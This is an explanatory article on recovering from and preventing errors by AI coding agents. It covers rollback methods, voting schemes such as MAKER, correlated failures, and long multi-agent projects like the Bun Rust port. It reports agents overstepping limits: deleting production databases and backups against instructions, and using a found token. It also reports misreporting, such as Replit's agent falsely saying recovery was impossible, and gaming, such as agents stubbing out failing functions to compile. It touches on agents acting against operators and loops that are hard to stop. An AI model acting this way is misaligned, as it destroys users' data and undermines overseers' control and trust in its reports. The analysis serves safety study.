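Some blocks were reasonable, such as one that stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file it had been instructed to treat as evidence. But the system also blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the reviewer's reply, and the agent had to work around every block. The reviewer was instructed not to block an action merely because it might fail, so it wasn't looking for most of the mistakes that make these tasks fail. We can't infer much about better supervisors from this result, but it is a warning that checking every step can cause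 more failures than it prevents.

### When to go back, how far, and what to remember

In all these experiments, a program reported to the agent that its work had failed and identified the requirement it had missed. Zhuang and colleagues list this reliance on an external checker as a limitation.

A month later, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, used a language model to detect problems. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, uses the agent's own model for every part of the recovery and organises it around three questions.

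In AgentRewind, a reviewer checks the agent's work every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last review raised concerns. The agent can also ask for a review when it is stuck. Asking doesn't automatically cause a rollback, because the reviewer may decide that the agent should carry on.

To decide where to resume, the model first narrows the cause of the failure to a stretch of the run. It then looks within that stretch for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle arose, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

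After a rollback, the agent keeps its goal, what it has learned about its surroundings, a history of how far earlier attempts got, and an explanation of the latest failure. It does not keep claims about its current state, because the rollback may have made them false. In a simulated house, for example, it could remember that a cupboard is locked, but not that it is holding the key.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and the GAIA questions. It had the highest average success rate with every model, beating the strongest alternative by 3.09 points with Qwen3-14B, 6.57 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.04 with Qwen3.8-27B. On GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a method that restarts the task with written reflections did about two points better. The researchers attribute this partly to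 the 24-step limit, which leaves little room to use a rollback. The restarting method was also allowed up to 24 steps in each of its two attempts.

These gains are smaller than AgentRewind's 26-point gain over continuing, but they are more fairly compared with its 8- to 10-point gain over restarting. The checker may explain some of the remaining gap, but the tasks and models also differ too much to estimate its share.

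Rollback does not always help. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, inspects a run at regular intervals and goes back when a step looks unreliable. With DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate was 48%, against 63% for an agent with no recovery method. Timing seems to be part of the reason. On the science experiments with the same model, the new method succeeded 77% of the time with flexible review times but only 69% with fixed ones, although the fixed schedule led to more reviews and rollbacks. It succeeded 73% of the time when only the agent could ask for a review. An agent on its own therefore misses some of the moments when it should go back, and a badly timed reviewer sends it back when it should carry on.

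The simulated tasks also make restoration unusually easy. When there was no saved state, the researchers reset the simulation and replayed the agent's earlier actions. This works when the same actions always have the same effects. An operator who replayed an agent's actions on real systems would place any orders and send any emails a second time.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent deleting real data shows a different problem with recovery. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

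According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

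Other evidence was available at the time. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. Neon, which provides the databases for Replit's apps, says it keeps a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, so Replit can return a database to any moment in that period. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups and a one-click way to restore them.

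The agent caused the damage and was also wrong about it, so someone who believed its answer might have given up on data that still existed. Because the history covered only seven days, a week's delay could have made the loss permanent. AgentRewind avoids this particular error because it gets its list of checkpoints from the recording system rather than from the model's account.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback systems and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's later documentation describes rollbacks that leave the database alone unless the user chooses to include it, and production databases must be restored separately. This makes sense because returning a live database to an earlier state erases the orders and messages customers have added since. But if an operator restores only the code,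 it may no longer match the data, a milder version of the mismatch that caused problems for the agents in the AgentRewind experiment.

### When the backups go too

Lemkin could recover his data because the deletion left the data's history intact. In several incidents in 2026, the backups the user could see disappeared along with the data.

In April, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted all the backups on the storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so a single command could remove both. The company began rebuilding its records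 by hand.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, relays the hosting company Railway's account. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. It used the token to send a deletion command directly to Railway's API. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API carried out deletions immediately.

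Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated it could not recover the database or any backups, but within days it restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, though he doesn't say whether the restored data came from those. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and to the backups themselves.

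A similar incident had happened in February. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code wiped the systems behind his online courses, including two and a half years of students' work and all the automated snapshots. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop led the software to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev had approved the command himself, according to BestHub's summary. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a snapshot he could not see and restored it within about 24 hours.

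Others did not get everything back. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that a Swedish television show had lost a finished season. The backup system had failed, and the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The claim that an agent deleted the edit comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

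These few publicised cases can't show how often agents destroy data or how often it is recovered, but they do show why it matters whether the agent can delete the backup. Suppose that an agent deletes the database in one run out of 1,000, and that the backup independently turns out to be unusable one time in 100. The operator then loses the data for good in one run out of 100,000. If the same command also deletes the backup, the operator loses the data in one run out of 1,000, the same as with no backup. In Grigorev's case, and probably in PocketOS's, the surviving copies were beyond the agent's permissions.

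A snapshot therefore needs to be protected by credentials that the agent can neither use nor find. AgentRewind stores its snapshots outside the workspace, which protects them from ordinary work on the task's files. But an agent that can run any command on the same machine could still delete them unless its permissions or a sealed-off environment prevented it. According to GUVI's summary, Replit's newer design goes further by copying the code at every checkpoint to a remote store where it cannot be changed, and by restricting the agent to a development database.

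This separation matters even more if an agent is acting against its operator. An agent that deletes a database by accident would delete the backups only by chance, whereas one trying to cause lasting damage would look for them. As far as anyone knows, the PocketOS agent had no such aim, but it still found and used a token that nobody had given it for the job.

### Effects that no snapshot covers

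Even a perfectly protected snapshot restores only what it contains. AgentRewind covers the files in the workspace, with small exceptions such as empty folders and, for a few tasks, the repository's history. It can't undo a network request, a call to another company's service or a change in a program running elsewhere. Yu and colleagues report the same limit in their method, which can't retract an email the agent has already sent.

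In the AgentRewind experiments, nearly everything that mattered was a file, so a rewind could undo nearly everything. An agent that runs a business or deals with customers spends much of its time on actions that other people see and respond to, which a rewind can't undo. Rollback may do harm in these settings if the operator isn't careful. If an agent returns to a checkpoint from before it paid a supplier, its context has no record of the payment unless a note mentions it, so it may pay again. The context-only rewind in the ablation table has the same problem, because it restores the agent's context but not its files.

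Operators can make some of these effects reversible by delaying them. Railway's 48-hour wait does this for deletions, and an operator could hold an agent's emails or payments for an hour. But a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent has no faster route to the same result. The PocketOS agent had a faster route, although nobody had set it up for agents.

Disclosed information is the hardest thing to roll back. In the MettleBench security task, the agent had to delete the leaked passwords from the repository and also list them so that someone could replace them, because deleting a password doesn't make it secret again. The same limit applies to an agent working against its operator. On a machine it controlled, it could save its own files and retry a failed step as often as it liked, but it could not roll back an alert that a security team had already seen. The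 operator also could not use a snapshot to take back data that the agent had already copied elsewhere.

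## Voting at every step: the million-step Towers of Hanoi run

AgentRewind depended on a program that could judge the agent's work. An operator who has no such verifier can give the same step to several agents and accept the answer they agree on. If the agents make their mistakes at random, two will rarely make the same one, so an answer several agents share is probably right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab (2025) applied this idea to every step of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Their system, MAKER, made over a million moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

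### How MAKER chooses a move

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

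MAKER gives each agent a single move to make:

1. It sends the model the rules, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position that results. Every request goes to a fresh agent with no other context.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format.
3. It counts each remaining answer as a vote, and keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
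4. It passes the winning position on to the agents that make the next move.

Discarding long or malformed answers matters because they are often a sign of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the agent tried to move a disk that had another disk on top of it, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

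### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Let p be the chance that an agent gets a move right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers to a step are identical and so compete as one candidate. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is then

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The reason is that every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by k has a mirror image, with the right and wrong votes swapped, in which the right answer wins by k. The mirror image is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely, where p is the probability that a single agent is right. If p is 0.998, the odds that a single agent is right are 499 to 1. Requiring a lead of two votes squares those odds, and requiring a lead of three cubes them, to about 124 million to 1.

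For a task of s steps, every vote has to come out right, so the chance of completing the whole task is

p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With 20 disks and p = 0.998, this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of an error-free run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% | 2.01 |
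| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% | 3.01 |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% | 4.02 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at a given step about 499 times less likely, so the task can be about 499 times as long for the same overall chance of success. For a 95% chance, a lead of three is enough for about 6 million steps, and a lead of four for about 3 billion. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if agents got one move in ten wrong, a lead of eight would be enough for the 20-disk puzzle, at an average of about ten votes per move.

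### Why each agent makes only one move

An operator could instead ask each agent for a long list of moves and vote on the lists. Two lists count as the same vote only if every move matches, and long lists rarely match. An agent that gets each move right with probability p = 0.998 would get 10,000 moves in a row right about once in 500 million attempts.

If each agent makes m moves, the researchers' estimate of the total cost is proportional to

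s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

With p = 0.998 and the lead held at three, lists of 100 moves cost 22% more than single moves. Lists of 1,000 moves cost seven times as much, and lists of 10,000 about 500 million times as much. An agent this accurate could therefore use fairly long lists if p stayed fixed, as the formula assumes, but the researchers point out that a model's accuracy falls as its context fills up with earlier moves.

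### The run and the evidence for independence

Before the full run, the researchers tested various models on a random sample of moves. Small models had about as low an error rate as more advanced reasoning models, and the rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because it was cheap for its accuracy, and calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success.

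MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle with every move correct. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more. One success can't confirm that MAKER had a 95% chance of success, since a system with a 50% chance could easily have succeeded too. But it does rule out a chance of practically zero, which is what a single agent would have had.

To test whether agents repeat each other's mistakes, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves. No move was wrong in both runs. If errors were independent and occurred at two moves in 1,000, we would expect 0.04 shared errors, so the result is consistent with independence. But it is also consistent with shared errors at up to about 3 moves in 10,000, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle.

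The full run contained more shared errors than would be expected if errors were independent. In that case, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The researchers found a much higher count when they allowed long answers and repaired malformed ones, and the count fell when they discarded such answers.

One move, at step 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The paper prints an example of each of the three competing answers. In both wrong answers, the agent misread the order of the disks on one peg and chose the same illegal move, but the resulting positions differed, so MAKER counted the answers separately. The right answer won by exactly three votes over its nearest rival, so if there were no other candidates, the right answer and the illegal move each had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes. If MAKER had counted votes for moves alone, the right move would have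 led by at most two votes at that point, and might have trailed. Extra samples confirmed that the right answer kept pulling ahead of each rival, but on this move the agents came close to sharing a mistake that more voting could not fix.

### What the researchers supplied

Every request included a rule that determines the next move, so the agents did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could do the same. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one.

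The researchers also divided the task into steps in advance, and an agent needed only a few lines of text to complete any step. Each step has exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can tell whether two agents agree by checking whether their answers are identical.

Few long tasks are like this. Two agents that fix the same software bug will usually write different patches, and both may work, so counting identical answers would be of little use. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would then affect the count.

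They also tried having the agents divide up the work themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the solutions. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards tasks that nobody has planned in advance, although a multiplication still has only one right answer.

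### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows more generally that, as one model casts more votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most likely answer is correct. On the other questions, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

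Suppose that the model's most likely answer is wrong at one step in 100,000. This would barely change the model's average accuracy, and a sample of 10,000 steps would have only about a 10% chance of including such a step. But a million-step run would contain ten of them on average. Only about one run in 22,000 would contain none and so be able to succeed, however many votes the agents cast at each step. Those odds apply only if each run involves new steps. If the operator restarted the same task, the agents would fail at the same steps again.

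These are *correlated failures*, which tend to affect several runs or models at the same point, so extra copies help less than they would if failures were independent. Voting is more vulnerable to them than restarting with a verifier. If only one run in a hundred finds the right answer, restarts can still succeed because the verifier will accept it, but that answer would lose a vote at least 99 times out of 100.

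### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. Its promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to work separately, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be included. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

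Six of the programs never failed, and all were correct on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In one case, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made some of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and that the specification was not to blame.

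Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while two out of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. That is a 19-fold improvement, but independent failures would have made it more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covers one small application and doesn't show that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

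It may not be easy to make programs fail more independently. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures. It is also hard to show that failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. For a task like MAKER's, being 95% confident that the most likely answer is wrong on fewer than one step in a million would require testing about 3 million steps without finding such an error.

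In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

| Programs | Predicted | Observed |
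|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but at least in Pascal and Rust, their failures coincided more often than independent failures would, and by a wider margin than the students' did. The observed counts are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused most of these failures.

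### How often language models share errors

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure whether different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

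Models from the same company shared more errors than others, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Switching to better models may therefore make the remaining errors harder to remove by voting. Shared errors also make language models less reliable as verifiers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

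Some of the agreement may come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On a few of them, all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed.

In a test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but an operator with a good verifier could have used many right answers that the vote discarded.

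Several votes from one model can be worth even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. The median error correlation between repeated votes from the same model was 1.00, on a scale where 0 means errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Taking a majority of three such votes hardly helped. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families.

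In Li and Hai's simplified model of a committee, a correlation of ρ sets a lower limit on the error rate of a majority vote, however many members vote:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is each member's accuracy. If every member is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, an infinitely large committee is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member.

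By a related formula, N correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is now the plain correlation between votes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which tested voting on competition mathematics, eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Asking each copy of the model to try a different strategy, the obvious remedy, did not work in the paper's experiments, and using a better model mattered much more.

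MAKER took all its votes from one model, which Li and Hai's results suggest is nearly useless. It succeeded because its agents were following an explicit rule, and their rare errors were mostly slips that another attempt would not repeat. Li and Hai's models had to judge whether something was true or correct, and a misconception will usually lead a model to the same error again. Voting therefore helps less the more a task depends on judgement rather than on following instructions. When GPT-5 failed a task in all six of METR's runs, the cause was probably more than slips.

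### Erratic errors and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

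The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because longer tasks tend to be harder, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more erratic, though about as accurate overall. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but if anything less consistent on the hardest ones.

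Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their conclusion resembles the argument that unreliable agents pose limited danger, but they do not dismiss the accidents.

One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that an agent's results can vary even when it has a consistent goal. According to *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, critics objected that the study measures whether repeated attempts produce the same errors and can't support broad claims about goals. The post is a weak source, since LessWrong rejected it as machine-written, but the objection is sound. An agent that tried to steal a password by a different method in every run would produce varied results while pursuing the same goal.

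The other reason is that operators can reduce variance. The researchers showed this by averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If 80% of a model's error is variance and 20% is bias, averaging eight answers removes 70% of the total error, and two-thirds of what remains is bias. The averaged answer is much more accurate than a single attempt, but its remaining errors are more consistent.

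Hägele and colleagues doubt that this would work for agents acting in the world, because the operator usually can't reset the world and try again. Their objection applies to averaging whole runs, but MAKER avoids the problem by voting on each move before making it. An operator could likewise ask ten copies of an agent whether to send a payment, then send it once or not at all, depending on the vote. The copies would all need to see the same situation, and the operator would need a way to tell when they agree, which is easier for a yes-or-no decision than for a choice of what to write.

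### What voting does to a wrong aim

Voting of this kind could prevent many tail failures. Suppose an agent wrongly decides, at random, to delete a database once in 1,000 times. If copies of the agent vote and deletion needs a lead of three votes, the chance falls to about one in a billion. But if something such as a misleading file name leads most copies to choose deletion, voting makes deletion more likely.

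Voting also amplifies the more likely choice when an agent's aims differ from its operator's. If each copy has a 40% chance of choosing a harmful action, a vote that requires a lead of ten reduces that chance to 2%. If each copy has a 60% chance, the vote raises it to 98%. An operator who adds voting to make an agent dependable therefore also makes it better at pursuing any unwanted aim it consistently has. An aim once hidden by erratic mistakes may then show up as a pattern, which makes it easier to notice but also more likely to succeed.

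Better models could have a similar effect without any voting. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into a model's failure to follow its training objective and the difference between that objective and what its developers intended. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, this difference will become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink.

Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in dividing work into tiny steps. An agent that sees only one step has little chance to pursue a plan of its own, and an operator can audit and restrict what it does. But the agent also can't tell what the whole plan is for. MAKER's agents received their strategy in every request and would have carried out a harmful one just as reliably if each step had looked harmless.

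## Many short runs on one software project

Voting suits steps with a single right answer, like the moves in MAKER's puzzle. In programming, a good test suite can replace the vote, since any version that works will pass. In 2026, Jarred Sumner and Nicholas Carlini, both at Anthropic, used test suites to complete programs far too large for a single run. Their agents worked in short runs and saved the results in files for later runs to continue from.

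### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

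He first spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. The agents that translated the code followed these two files, so none of them had to hold the whole plan in its context.

After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. Each file went through the same steps:

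1. One agent translated the file into Rust.
2. Two reviewing agents looked for faults, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
3. A fourth agent applied the corrections, and the result went into git as a new saved version of the project.

About 50 scripted loops of this kind ran over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. The early loops translated the whole program, but none of the translation worked. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up by section of the program. Once the program compiled, they worked through failing tests in the same way. On the first run of the full test suite on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did.

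The compiler and the tests turned a year's work into a list of small jobs, each with a clear finishing point. If an agent failed to fix an error, the error appeared again at the next check and another agent could try.

### What the engineer had to fix

Some failures would have recurred no matter how often the agents restarted. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing the same folder began to disrupt each other's work. One used git to set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back, and then an agent ran a reset command, which discards all uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid every git command except committing a specific file.

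Later, when their task was to make the program compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for mistakes of this kind and changed the process that produced them instead of correcting code by hand. But *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that agents also fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, while he and his team got some sleep.

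The models cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents for each line of the original program. That figure leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after 14 May, when the port passed every test and he merged it into the main version of Bun. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust version 14 weeks later, on 20 August.

### What the tests missed

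Bun's test suite has over 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check either version of the program. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. This matters because an agent could skip or delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

By July he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a line of Zig both added a file to a list and checked the result. The Rust version of that check exists only in test builds, so the released program skipped the check and never added the file. An agent comparing the two lines could easily miss the difference, and a second reviewer running the same model might well miss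 it too.

Another fault came from a poor handover between runs. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, but no later run did. Real projects hit the lower limit and crashed, partly because the limit exposed an old indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why anyone should trust a million new lines to a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old ones. The question is fair, since the 19 faults show that the tests did miss things. But a port has an easier standard to meet than a program written from scratch, because it only has to behave like the old one, and it can inherit behaviour that no test covers. The agents translated the code closely, so most of that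 behaviour should have carried over, including some of the old bugs.

### A compiler from a restart loop

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, and it can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, with some help on one of them.

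The core of the harness is a script of a few lines that runs in an endless loop. Whenever an agent's session finishes, the script starts another with the same instructions and no memory of earlier sessions. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files, which each new agent used to work out the state of the project. An average session cost about $10 and lasted less than three hours, even assuming all 16 agents worked around the clock, so a session that achieved nothing wasted little money or time.

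No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only one claim and the other agent had to pick a different one. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file.

This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. But building Linux was one huge test, and sixteen agents did no better on it than one because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

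Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test used GCC for a random majority of Linux's files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the result worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, switching some of those files back to GCC narrowed down the cause. If one file among 4,000 were faulty, halving the candidates each time would find it in 12 builds. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

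The checkpoint calculations for long tasks rest on the assumption that someone can judge unfinished work. In this project, GCC made that possible because it could do every part of the job that the new compiler couldn't yet do.

Progress stalled near the end. New features and fixes often broke things that already worked, although Carlini had added automatic checks to prevent this. On one type of processor, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' compiler produced a version over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it hands this part to GCC. The agents' compiler also produces less efficient programs than GCC does, even with GCC's optimisations off.

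Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Restarts let a model work for much longer, but they probably could not have made up for the difference in ability between the two models.

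### Why bad work did little damage

In both projects, a program could reject bad work, which took far less effort than having a person read it. Git kept the earlier versions, so agents could undo a mistake and keep the good work around it, much as AgentRewind's agents did. Almost everything the agents did also affected only the project itself.

Much of the checking relied on tests and software that people had written years earlier. Sumner had Bun's own tests, and Carlini had existing compiler tests and GCC. Carlini still spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. An operator with no existing tests would have to write them before a loop like this could help much.

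Keeping the work in files also makes the project harder to stop. Ending one of Carlini's sessions would achieve little, because the next one would read the same files and continue. Someone would have to end the loops or cut off their access to the files or the model. One agent accidentally stopped its own loop by shutting down the program that was running the script.

### Outside assessments

Both accounts come from Anthropic employees writing about Anthropic's models, and the company has owned Bun since December 2025. Outsiders have confirmed parts of them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that it contained the unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on the Rust version, describes a memory test in which the old version used more than 900 megabytes after about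 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the C compiler. According to Willison, he was generally impressed and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" rather than an experimental research project.

The port has drawn more criticism. Kelley, whose relationship with Sumner had broken down before the port, disputes parts of Sumner's account. Sumner writes that his team was already testing Bun around the clock with randomly generated inputs, while Kelley says the team told him it did no such testing. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen lists missed release dates and over 5,000 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. He also argues that the port can't deliver the promised memory safety because it contains too much "unsafe" code, in which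 Rust allows operations it can't check. Sumner says about 4% of the code is unsafe, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries.

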